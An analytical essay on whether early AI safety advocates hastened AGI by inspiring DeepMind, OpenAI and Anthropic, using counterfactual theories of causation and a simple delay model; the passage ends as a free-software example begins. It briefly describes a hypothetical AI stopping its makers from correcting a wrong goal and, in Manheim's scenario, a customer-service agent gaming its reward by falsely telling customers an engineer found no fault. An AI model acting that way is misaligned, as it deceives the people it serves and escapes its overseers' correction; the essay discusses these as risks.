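# Would a Technology Have Been Developed Without Its Advocates? Counterfactual Reasoning and the Early AI Safety Community

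## The claim that AI safety advocates started the AI race

The early AI safety community was a loose network of writers, researchers and donors who warned, from about 2000 to 2015, that machines smarter than people could be dangerous. Some of its members and some of its critics now believe that the warnings sped up the development of such machines by helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three firms that compete to build them.

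Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this claim on 3 February 2023, two months after his company released ChatGPT. He wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety community and its best-known writer, "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, including Altman himself, had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people would discuss the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's newsletter item *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduced the post later that month.

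Altman's post is better evidence about OpenAI than about DeepMind. He co-founded OpenAI and can speak first-hand about that decision, but he did not co-found DeepMind and may have been repeating what others told him. The same month, Yudkowsky predicted on a podcast that reckless advances in AI would soon kill everyone, and Smoking Robot interpreted Altman's post as an attack in a public quarrel. Someone who tells a critic that he caused what he opposes has a motive to put the claim strongly. The two men also do not seem to have been close. In December 2022, Yudkowsky told Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Any influence Yudkowsky had on OpenAI's founding in 2015 would therefore have come through his writing and other people, which makes it harder to trace.

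### The community and the three firms

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also started LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning where AI was a constant subject. At Oxford University, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These institutions attracted readers, a few researchers and some rich donors from the technology industry.

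They mainly feared that a system much better than people at planning and invention might, without any malice, pursue the wrong goal and be good at reaching it. Its makers might specify the goal badly or instil a different one by accident, and a system that could outmanoeuvre them could also stop them from correcting the mistake. Members of the community therefore wanted researchers to solve what they came to call the alignment problem before anyone built AGI. The problem is how to make an AI system pursue what people intend. On this view, speeding up AGI is harmful even if the people who do so mean well, because it leaves less time for the research.

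The community also worked hard to be heard. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the community, has described setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. They chose the name carefully, and the university's prestige and a distinguished board made the subject hard to dismiss as cranky. Tallinn then approached several AI companies, including DeepMind, that he thought should know the safety argument. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, the subject reached a wider public in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute opened, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced concern. OpenAI was founded in 2015. That order of events fits the claim that the warnings led to OpenAI, but it would fit equally well if progress in AI had prompted both.

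Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Its founding statement described both the possible benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly. OpenAI later added a commercial arm and became widely known through ChatGPT.

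Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, presenting it as a company that would be more careful about safety. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes directly with the other two.

### The argument in four premises

Altman's post is a remark, and people who repeat the charge often leave its steps unstated. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

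1. People or ideas from the early AI safety community were causes of the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. Without them, no one else would soon have founded equivalent firms.
3. The firms brought advanced AI forward by a substantial time.
4. The gains in safety that came from the firms and the community did not make up for this.

The conclusion is that the community did more harm than good by its own standards. Someone who accepts the history and the speed-up but rejects the final premise concludes only that the community accelerated AI, and may even welcome it. In his post, Altman claimed only acceleration and did not call it bad.

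Most of the argument consists of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if some actual event, person or group had been absent. An example is "Without Yudkowsky's writing, OpenAI would not exist." Lawyers use the but-for test to turn such claims into judgements about causes: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. This test is stricter than the everyday idea of helping. Suppose a donor gives a new company a twentieth of its first funds, and another investor was waiting to supply the same sum. The donor helped, but the gift fails the test because the company would have opened without it. Altman said that Yudkowsky "helped" DeepMind find money, which could be true even if DeepMind would have found it anyway. He also said that Yudkowsky was "critical" to the decision to start OpenAI, which comes close to a but-for claim.

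The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Letters, investment records and founders' recollections can show whether the community helped start the firms. The claim that nobody else would have started similar companies has to rest on indirect evidence, such as who else was trying at the time. The premise about speed concerns the technology, not the companies. Even if nobody else would have founded anything like OpenAI, research groups inside large companies might have produced similar systems at about the same time. People who think the speed-up was real still disagree about its size. Judging whether safety gained enough in return means weighing the lost years against different kinds of benefit, such as research the firms paid for or how cautious their managers were compared with likely rivals.

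A smooth story from Yudkowsky's essays to ChatGPT can hide how many premises it depends on. If someone gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. That is too low to blame safety advocates for the race, but it may still be high enough to change what a cautious donor does, because the harm in question is a higher risk of human extinction. The calculation is also cruder than the argument, since "soon" and "substantial" stand for amounts of time, and a speed-up of three months would matter much less than one of ten years.

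### Who presses the argument, and who doubts it

The fullest statement of regret from inside the community came from Oliver Habryka in January 2023. Habryka runs Lightcone, the Berkeley organisation that maintains LessWrong and that had opened offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. He and his colleague Ben Pace were telling users that the offices would close by the end of March. Among his reasons for closing them, Habryka wrote that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities around them, had played a substantial part in the founding of all three firms, and that he would feel better about a world in which none of the firms existed. He believed that the community had had a large counterfactual effect on when advanced AI would arrive, though he said he felt quite uncertain about the whole question.

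In an earlier message, from October 2022, Habryka argued that talk of the danger seemed to make people keener to race towards AGI, and that people who worried about the danger were responsible for a large share of progress towards AGI. He acknowledged that the second observation might have another explanation, which he thought somewhat less likely. The community might attract intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, and such people tend to be good at AI research. This possibility matters a good deal to the argument because, if it is right, many of the same people might have gone into AI without the community's encouragement.

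Habryka also suspected that some safety research had contributed to the race. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so attracted a great deal of investment. He also worried that Anthropic's plan was essentially to do advanced research in order to have a say in decisions about AI, while the public had to trust its leaders' character.

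These were messages to colleagues on office chat. Habryka did not estimate how much time had been lost or say who else might have founded the firms. He was writing soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the same circles, and he said the collapse had greatly reduced his trust in those circles. In favor of his credibility, he was criticizing his own past work, and he acted on his doubts by closing a project he had built.

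Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, had made a similar claim by mid-2021. It is known largely through Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of work on AI risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger reported Nielsen's view that concern about AI among effective altruists had caused the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and had accelerated AI progress overall. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.) Berger would not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad. He raised the case as an example of how well-meant warnings might do harm, and said he had not seen the movement grapple with it much.

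Altman credited one man, while Nielsen, according to Berger's summary, pointed to effective altruism. DeepMind opened in 2010, before effective altruism had its name, so for DeepMind, at least, the claim makes sense only if it refers to the older network around the Singularity Institute and Bostrom. Habryka included both the ideas and two overlapping communities in his claim.

Nielsen (2025) has since argued more broadly, in *ASI existential risk*, that much alignment work is well intentioned but speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, partly because others can easily use the techniques behind "safe" systems to build less safe ones. If he is right, a defender of the community cannot simply count alignment research as a gain that offsets the lost time, because some of that research would also have contributed to the loss. Nielsen does not treat the people involved as cynics, and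 he notes that many who worry about the risk have given up fortunes they could have made by building the technology.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman writes in his essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind was already the leading laboratory when Musk heard the arguments of people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom and became persuaded that there was something to worry about. Yudkowsky also thinks the outcome was bad, and has written that the launch of OpenAI wrecked humanity's chances of survival. This does not mean he accepts Altman's account of Yudkowsky's role in it.

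Doubters raise different objections. One reader who answered Habryka accepted the claim for Anthropic but wanted more evidence for OpenAI and DeepMind, arguing that key people meeting at a community's conferences is far from showing that OpenAI would not have existed without that community. Other readers agreed that the community's influence was large but were glad of it, because they expected that AGI would otherwise have come from the finance industry or from big technology companies with less interest in the danger.

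Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, has made a related argument about OpenAI. He agrees that faster progress, other things equal, is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thinks that without OpenAI another company would have been doing similar things, probably with less concern about the risks, so he sees OpenAI's role as a gain for safety. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant that came with a seat on OpenAI's board for some years.

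### What turns on the answer

Campaigners who warn that AGI could end the world also tell their audience that AGI is possible and would be enormously powerful, and some listeners may decide to build it. Berger illustrated the general problem with hypothetical round numbers in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If one in every thousand people who start thinking about humanity's vast future would rather end it, and ending it is a thousand times easier than protecting it, then drawing attention to the subject could be very dangerous. He saw the same difficulty in talking about engineered pandemics. Nobody alleges that the founders of the AI firms wanted a catastrophe, so their case would be a milder version, in which sincere concern led to competition.

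Donors have a related problem. Berger said one attraction of work on global health is that one can plausibly look back and find that "the world went differently than it would have counterfactually". For someone who funded early work on AI risk, the same finding might mean that they helped start the AI race. Donors cannot tell whether a grant did good or harm just from the recipient's success. They need to know what would have happened to the work, and to the people doing it, without the grant.

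Founders of safety-minded AI companies usually argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. This counterfactual contradicts the second premise. If other firms were coming regardless, a careful entrant adds little speed and may improve the outcome; otherwise, it creates the competition it hoped to moderate. The community's defenders cannot credit it with making the leading firms more careful while treating those firms' existence as inevitable, unless they can say which other firms would have led and how those firms would have behaved.

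The answer may also depend on the date. Another reader of Habryka's messages wondered why the community's influence on OpenAI's founding more than seven years earlier should count as a reason to close an office in 2023. According to Altman, AGI was so far outside respectable discussion in 2010 that one writer's help in finding money could matter. After ChatGPT, a laboratory that lost a safety-minded founder or investor could find a replacement far more easily, so conclusions about the early years do not directly apply to someone deciding whether to start or fund a laboratory now.

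## How to state the question: what is removed and what counts as the same technology

People who disagree about whether advanced AI would have been developed anyway are often answering different questions. The question can be whether the technology would exist at all, when it would have arrived, what form it would have taken, or who would have controlled it.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Someone might believe that a program of this kind was bound to appear, but that without OpenAI it would have appeared in 2024 instead of 2022, sold by Google as a feature of office software instead of offered as a free public chatbot. These beliefs are consistent, and a person who holds all of them could honestly answer either yes or no when asked whether ChatGPT would have happened anyway.

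Philosophers of science have had the same trouble asking whether scientific results are inevitable. Ian Hacking once asked readers to rate, from one to five, how far they thought science could have turned out differently. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, argues that such a scale is a mistake: "Contingency is a 'what' question, not a 'how much' question." Two people who both pick four may disagree about which parts of science could have been different and what those parts depended on. If the United States Congress had funded basic research more generously, for instance, physicists might have built the Superconducting Super Collider and found the same particle, the Higgs boson, earlier and in America instead of Europe. Andrew Pickering made a much bolder claim, that physics could have been just as successful without ever arriving at quarks.

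Martin reports that Hacking takes a position between the extremes. History and culture influence which questions scientists ask, but once they have properly answered a question, the answer is in some sense inevitable. This applies quite well to scaling, which means improving AI models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Anyone who tried scaling on a large enough budget would have found the same thing, because whether it works is a fact about the world. But whether anyone would have paid to try it in 2019 depended on the people involved.

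The description of the technology can also settle the answer in advance. If "the technology" means the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, it obviously required OpenAI, but if it means computers that do useful things with language, probably no single person or movement could have prevented it. Hacking noticed a similar problem with the conditions that are held fixed. Someone who wants to show that a result was inevitable can keep adding conditions (the same questions, the same instruments, the same starting assumptions) until the claim is only that identical investigations give identical results. Likewise, it is true that AI "would have come anyway, given the same investors, the same researchers and the same ambitions", but this doesn't show whether the people who supplied the ambitions made a difference.

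What counts as the same technology depends on what the argument is for. The charge against the early AI safety community is that it shortened the time before machines become dangerous. For judging that charge, two systems count as the same technology if they can do about the same range of intellectual work, regardless of design or owner. Design and ownership matter for a separate part of the charge, the question of whether gains in safety made up for the lost time.

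### Which alternative history to imagine

Once the description is fixed, we still have to decide what the world without the cause looks like. The standard philosophical account comes from David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973), in which a "possible world" is a complete way things could have been. Lewis held that, for any possible A, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. If C happens in some of the most similar worlds with A but not others, then C only *might* have happened.

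The answer then depends on what "similar" means. Kit Fine showed the difficulty in 1975 with an example. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which he presses it and the mechanism fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature matters most, then keeping history exactly as it was for as long as possible, then avoiding small, local breaches. Approximate resemblance after the change counts for little or nothing. So one should keep history as it was until shortly before the event in question, make the smallest change that removes the event, and work out what would have followed.

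Lewis's ranking rules out imagining another writer in Yudkowsky's place just because that keeps later events close to the real ones. There has to be evidence from before his removal that such a person was around and likely to act.

Max Weber had worked out a more practical method in 1906, which he called a judgement of "objective possibility". The historian mentally removes or alters one factor and uses general knowledge of how people and institutions behave to judge what could then have been expected. One of his examples was the battle of Marathon, where a Persian victory might have pushed Greek culture in a very different, more religious direction. Another was the pair of shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848. If the city was so tense that almost any incident would have started a rising, the shots explain little more than why it began at that hour. Weber also held that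 historians cannot explain an event in every detail, so they have to pick out the features they care about, and a cause can matter for one feature and not for another.

Chance complicates both methods. Martin uses John Beatty's distinction between two senses of "contingent". An outcome can be contingent because it depended on earlier conditions, so that different conditions would have led to a different outcome. It can also be contingent because it was unpredictable even from the same conditions, as Stephen Jay Gould suggested when he imagined replaying the history of life and getting different animals. If the founding of OpenAI was partly luck, then replaying 2015 with Yudkowsky still in place might also fail to produce it. A single imagined history without him and without OpenAI would therefore prove little. It is better to ask how much more likely OpenAI was with him than without him.

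Lewis and Weber say how to build an alternative history but give less help in judging one that somebody else has built. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleague Aaron Belkin tried to fill that gap in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Their criteria come to five if one combines the two that concern agreement with established theory and with statistical patterns:

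- The author should say exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow from it.
- The conditions that connect the change to the result should be able to hold together, both with each other and with the change itself.
- The author should rewrite as few historical facts as possible.
- The story should fit what we know about how such things generally go.
- It should have implications that someone can check against evidence from the real world.

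A story can meet all of these criteria and still be false. The criteria mainly rule out stories whose conclusion comes from something other than the stated change.

### Removing an introduction, a person or an idea

"Without the AI safety community" can mean very different changes. The smallest one worth considering removes a single introduction. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through the circle around the Singularity Institute, and he became one of their first backers. Suppose Thiel had been travelling that week and they had never met. Everything else about 2010 stays the same, including the founders' plans, skills and other contacts.

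If the only change were that DeepMind's founders missed a meeting with an investor, the technology would very likely still exist. The founders might have found another investor within months. If they had not, they might have taken their ideas to a university or a large company, and DeepMind might never have opened. By Lewis's standard, we should probably say only that DeepMind *might* have failed, because the missed meeting does not determine what the founders do next. On most versions of the story, the release date of a good chatbot would barely change, and it is not obvious whether it would be earlier or later.

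Removing Yudkowsky from 2000 onwards is a much larger change. The least disruptive way is to suppose that he takes up another career that year. The introduction to Thiel would then probably disappear too, along with LessWrong and the Singularity Institute as it actually developed. But Bostrom seems to have had some worries about AI independently of Yudkowsky, and Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had written much earlier about machines that might escape human control or surpass human intelligence. The technology would very likely still exist, but its date is harder to guess, because Yudkowsky's influence has had more than twenty years to spread through readers, donors and people who changed jobs. It is doubtful that either OpenAI or Anthropic would exist in the form we know.

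The effect of removing Yudkowsky depends on the year chosen. In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he recalls realising only in 2001 that alignment might be necessary. He also recalls telling the institute's main financial supporter so, which sharply changed the institute's public mission from its original aim of building a superhuman machine quickly. Removing him in 2000 therefore removes an enthusiast for AGI who had not yet become its critic. A counterfactual could instead leave him in place and remove only his change of mind. In that history, a persuasive writer spends the following years urging people to build AGI as fast as possible, and the technology might well arrive sooner than it did. So removing Yudkowsky could have the opposite effect to removing only his warnings.

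Removing him also leaves open what sort of concern would have developed instead. In *evalu's shortform*, the LessWrong user evalu can easily imagine AI safety still attracting passionate, intelligent people who waste their effort because they stick to catchy ideas, avoid conflict with their allies and are too panicked to think carefully. On this view, the early community mainly affected the quality of the concern. Evalu admires the community's habits of thought, and supports this guess with no comparison to an actual movement. Someone who replied to the post broadly agreed, but noted that effective altruists and people at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had also brought a strong culture of careful reasoning. If so, part of what evalu credits to the early community had another source.

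The most sweeping version of the counterfactual removes everyone's concern about AI risk. That would require a large change to history, one that silenced Wiener and Good, then Bostrom, then Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, two eminent AI researchers who became worried much later, and anyone else who had the same thought in any year since. The thought is easy to have, and it becomes more pressing as the machines improve. By 2025, a person with no connection to LessWrong or Oxford could have reached it by following the news.

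This version therefore removes both the people who learned the concern from the early AI safety community and those who would have reached it on their own. Any difference between that history and ours measures the importance of the idea. The community is responsible only for the concern that would not have existed without the community, so its own effect is probably smaller.

Nobody knows how many people would have discovered the risk independently. A commenter in the LessWrong debate described below pointed out that anyone capable of doing so had probably already come across Yudkowsky's version of it. Such people look like followers in the historical record even if they would have discovered the risk without him. The true number therefore lies somewhere between the number of people who cite nobody and the number who later became worried.

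The word "concern" is also ambiguous. A person can believe that AGI is possible without fearing it, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, but it is hard to fear AGI without believing that it is possible. We could remove the worry by supposing that nobody takes AGI seriously, but that changes far more, because researchers who do not believe in AGI have less reason to try to build it. Their lack of ambition could then delay the technology considerably, even if warnings about danger had never sped anything up.

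### "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline"

The most detailed attempt to imagine AI without the safety community is an essay David Manheim posted on LessWrong on 5 October 2025. He was responding to people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruists for starting the AI race and who, in his view, assume that AI companies would have cared about safety anyway.

In his alternative history, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never worry, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still develop the main techniques, but more slowly and with less excitement. In 2021, cloud companies begin to offer business customers "Language Parroting Systems", a dull service with quality roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nobody pushes hard to make the systems bigger. Hobbyists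 are the first to train much larger models and see the benefit, but they cannot afford to continue, and the big firms quietly copy the idea.

Scaling then starts late but moves quickly. Models reach the computing power of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, about three years after OpenAI released the real ones. By then they cost a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027, firms spend billions on models and use the results internally before outsiders notice. By 2028, this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, and the gap has shrunk from about three years to perhaps one.

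Almost nobody in the story worries about where the technology is heading. A telecoms company's automated agent, rewarded for closing complaints, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises and adds monitoring. Suppliers talk about "variance control" where suppliers in our world talk about safety. By the time people see safety as urgent, automated systems run so much of the economy that it is probably too late. Manheim concludes that the realistic alternative to safety-minded firms was a later discovery of scaling, followed by faster progress and far less attention to safety, though he acknowledges that "none of this is evidence."

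The essay's starting point does poorly by Tetlock and Belkin's criteria. Manheim removes some conversations, the worries of two leading scientists, and all serious interest in AGI at once, and the last of these probably has most of the effect. A reader cannot tell how much of the three-year gap comes from the absence of Yudkowsky and how much from the general lack of ambition. The essay also cannot count as evidence that a world without the community would pay less attention to safety, since Manheim assumes much of that at the outset. He still has to argue that accidents with deployed systems would not create the concern afresh, and here he has a fair point. As he told a commenter, some intelligent people still deny that language models reason at all, after years of hearing the opposite case.

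The fast finish depends on a change that has little to do with AI safety. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which limits how quickly production of those chips can grow. In the story, production problems during the pandemic and pressure from European competition regulators lead ASML to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others. Chip production can then expand very quickly when demand arrives. Manheim gives no strong reason why a lack of worry about AGI would make regulators act this way. Without the licences, a chip shortage might follow the late start, and the gap might not close.

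Some of Manheim's conditions are also hard to reconcile. In his story, the price of a GPT-4-sized model falls from over a hundred million dollars to a few million in three years. Chips do not get cheaper that fast, so most of the saving would have to come from better training methods. In our world, many of the people who worked on those methods entered the field because of the excitement and money that the story leaves out. Training data also grows a millionfold within months, from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to quintillions. That is far more than all the text people have ever put online, so nearly all of the data would have to be something else.

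Manheim spotted this kind of problem in a commenter's scenario. The commenter suggested that the makers of Replika, a chatbot companion app, might have rediscovered large language models and caused a public scandal about safety by another route. Manheim answered that Replika's early technology did not scale well and that the company soon moved to a model based on GPT-2, which came from OpenAI. If we remove OpenAI from history, we cannot assume that Replika would still have had such a model. The commenter had already come to think the scenario unlikely, because scandals over Meta's chatbots had led to so little action.

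Although the essay is fiction, it has testable implications. If Manheim is right that the large companies would have neglected scaling, their internal plans from before OpenAI's successes should show little interest in very large language models. If delayed technologies tend to catch up quickly because computing power and other inputs have become cheaper in the meantime, the history of other inventions should show the same pattern.

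The most substantial objection came from a long-standing LessWrong member with the username Unnamed. Unnamed's leading guess was that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom "or any direct replacement" would have looked much more like ours, at least up to 2025. Different people and organisations might have led the field, fewer people would have thought about doom or alignment, and progress would perhaps have been six months to a year behind. Unnamed argued that the idea of thinking machines was already everywhere, in philosophy courses, films, the publicity around the chess computer Deep Blue, and the forecasts of writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. Unnamed also thought that when Yudkowsky connected founders with funders, he was probably speeding up something that many other people were also trying to do.

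Manheim replied that people who argue like this "seem to assume nothing could really be different, technology is predetermined". He doubted that Microsoft or Facebook, given their goals, would have concentrated on language models. He added that solar power had been neglected for a couple of decades despite being within reach, and that the values of a firm's founders greatly affect how it behaves.

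The accusation is unfair to Unnamed, who allowed for different firms, a delay and less work on alignment, but Manheim's point about incentives does not depend on it. Martin describes a modest kind of contingency, in which a given set of causes is not enough to predict the outcome, though a fuller set might be. Familiar ideas and cheap computing may be such a set. They make it likely that someone will eventually try large language models, but we cannot predict from them which year a company will risk a lot of money on them. The solar example is weaker support, since solar power lost much of its appeal when oil became cheap again, and it is not clear that anything similar would have discouraged Google or Microsoft from developing language models.

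Unnamed and Manheim disagree partly because they imagine different removals. Unnamed removes two thinkers and their direct replacements but leaves Kurzweil, Moravec and a public that found AGI exciting. Manheim removes the excitement as well. Both could be right, with a gap of under a year in Unnamed's scenario and about three years in Manheim's. For the dispute about the early AI safety community, Unnamed's removal is closer to what critics such as Habryka have in mind, though ruling out direct replacements still exaggerates the community's effect if someone else would have stepped in. Unnamed's figure of six months to a year has no calculation behind it. A better estimate would require finding out who the "many people" pursuing similar opportunities were and how close they had come.

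## Replacement and delay: when someone else would have done it

Unnamed disagreed with Manheim, arguing that many other people were pursuing the same opportunities as Yudkowsky. If so, the but-for test oddly implies that whoever got there first did not cause the outcome, because someone else would have brought it about.

Philosophers study the problem with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. A moment later Billy's stone, which was also on course, flies through the place where the bottle stood. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle. But if she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken it, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Neither was Billy's, because Suzy's stone would have broken the bottle without his.

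This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces a result that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, treats such cases as a severe test for any theory of causation because our opinion about them is so clear, and a theory that cannot distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's must be mistaken.

Sometimes the backup never acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One pulls her trigger, and the other sees this and holds his fire. The second assassin is much harder for a historian to find than Billy. A witness could say where Billy's stone was going and how late it was, but the assassin may leave no trace unless he tells someone what he had planned. Some rival inventors finish and publish a little late, like Billy, while others hear that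 the invention already exists and drop the project.

So even if someone else would have founded DeepMind, the people who helped its founders may still have been among its causes. But their help would then have made less difference than it seems to have made, and we need a way to measure how much less.

### Causing an event and hastening it

One way to defend the claim that Suzy's throw caused the shattering is to say that Billy's stone would have produced a different shattering, a fraction of a second later. Lewis thinks this kind of answer is sometimes right. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but the hanging still caused his death, because without it he would have died a different death. The answer works less well for the bottle, because we normally say that an event such as a seminar or a wedding could have happened a bit later and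 still been the same event. We cannot count a slightly delayed shattering as a new event just to save the theory.

L. A. Paul proposed a better repair in 1998. On her account, an event depends on a cause if, without the cause, the event would have happened later or not at all. Suzy's throw meets this condition because it hastened the shattering, and Billy's does not. Lewis accepted the idea and extended it to causes that delay an event or change how it happens.

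The extension counts a great many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in December stops a forest from catching fire in January, and it burns in February instead. The rain affected when the fire happened, but most people would say it caused the delay, not the fire. A large dinner can slow down a poison, but few would call the dinner a cause of death. Lewis replied that we may ignore negligible influences. He counted Suzy's throw as the cause because it made much more difference than Billy's, which turned a yes-or-no question into one of degree.

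For a technology, it is usually better to start with how much difference a person or movement made. People who say that Suzy broke the bottle and people who say that it would have broken anyway can agree that she made it shatter half a second earlier. Unnamed and Manheim, too, could agree that AI would have come anyway and still disagree about how much later. The useful quantity is therefore the delay, the time between when a technology arrived and when it would have arrived without the person or movement. The delay is negative if they slowed the technology down.

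A cause can matter even if its absence would not have delayed the outcome. Lewis discusses a case in which a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers must obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. Without him, they would have advanced just as soon on the sergeant's order. But if he had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated. A founder with an equally quick rival can be in the major's position, deciding what gets built and on what terms without getting it built any sooner.

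### A simple model of the expected delay

A simple calculation shows what the delay depends on. Suppose the movement's side reaches an invention at rate *a* per year and everyone else independently reaches it at rate *b*. A rate of 0.2 per year means that in any short period the chance of success is 0.2 times the length of the period in years, so the average wait is 1/0.2, or five years. In this model, a side that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to the invention than when it started.

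With both sides at work, the rates add up, so the expected wait is 1/(*a* + *b*). Without the movement it is 1/*b*. The expected delay is the difference:

1/*b* − 1/(*a* + *b*) = *a* / (*b*(*a* + *b*))

The chance that the movement develops the technology first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The table compares a field where few people are trying to develop it with one where many are.

| | Quiet field | Busy field |
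|---|---|---|
| Movement's rate, *a* | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Everyone else's rate, *b* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected wait with the movement | 3.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Expected wait without it | 10 years | 2 years |
| Expected delay | 6.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Chance that the movement is first | two-thirds | two-thirds |

The movement is equally likely to be first in both fields, but its expected effect is five times as large in the quiet one. Knowing that a movement was first is therefore not enough to determine how much it mattered. Even a complete record of its actions would not be enough, because its effect also depends heavily on *b*, the rate for everyone else. If the movement in the busy field doubled its own rate to 2.0, the expected delay would rise only from 1.3 to 1.6 years, and no further increase could raise it above two years.

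The figures in the table suit a donor deciding in advance whether to support the movement, because they include the one-third of histories in which somebody else wins and the movement makes no difference. A historian usually knows who won. If the movement won, everyone else was still 1/*b* away on average when it succeeded, so the expected delay is ten years in the quiet field and two in the busy one. The donor and the historian can therefore quote different numbers for the same movement.

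The model's assumptions are convenient but often false. In most fields *b* rises with time, as parts get cheaper and more people notice the opportunity. If everyone else's rate in the quiet field is 0.1 for five years and 0.5 after that, the expected delay drops from 6.7 years to about 2.2. Manheim's account follows this pattern, with everyone else's rate rising over time.

A movement can also delay an invention by discouraging others from working on it. Suppose others would have produced the invention at a rate of 0.5 per year without the movement, but most of them stay away because the movement seems to be handling the problem, and their rate falls to 0.1. If the movement's own rate is 0.2, the expected wait rises from two years to 3.3. The movement has a two-thirds chance of being first, even though its involvement has increased the expected wait by more than a year.

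### Why the gap to the runner-up misleads

Nobody can look up *b*, but people can often look up the runner-up lag, the observed time between the first to achieve something and the second. This lag equals the delay if everyone else carried on as they would have done without the leader. In that case, Billy's stone arrives when it would have arrived anyway, and the gap between the stones is the time that Suzy saved.

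Even then, a single gap is weak evidence of how fast outsiders typically are. In the model above, a runner-up lag of one year gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average wait of about three months to almost forty years. Narrowing that range takes many cases, so rates of independent invention across whole fields are worth collecting. The runner-up also has to come from outside the movement. If the movement's donors and ideas produced both the leader and the runner-up, removing the movement would remove both, and the gap between them is irrelevant.

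The runner-up lag underestimates the leader's effect if the leader inspired or taught the runner-up. Suppose outsiders would have needed another ten years on average without the leader, but need only two and a half after reading the leader's papers and hiring some of the leader's staff. The observed lag will average two and a half years, a quarter of the leader's real effect. Merely proving that something is possible can also shorten the lag, since a manager who thought the original project too risky may fund a copy.

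The lag between the leader and the next group overstates the delay if the leader's presence discouraged others. Outsiders who were two years from success may give up when the leader announces a working product, because there is little reward for finishing second. If the next group then takes ten years, the lag is five times the delay that the leader's absence would have caused. Like the assassin who held his fire, the outsiders who gave up won't appear in a list of finished projects.

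The two errors can occur together, and they may not cancel out. It helps to look at dated evidence of what the runner-up was doing before the leader succeeded, at what the runner-up took from the leader, and at who stopped work.

### Free software: GNU, Linux and BSD

The history of free operating systems has all these complications and is unusually well documented. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs work. Its core, the kernel, shares memory, processor time and devices such as disks among those programs. In the 1980s many universities used Unix, an operating system from the American telephone company AT&T, which charged for a licence to see and change the source code.

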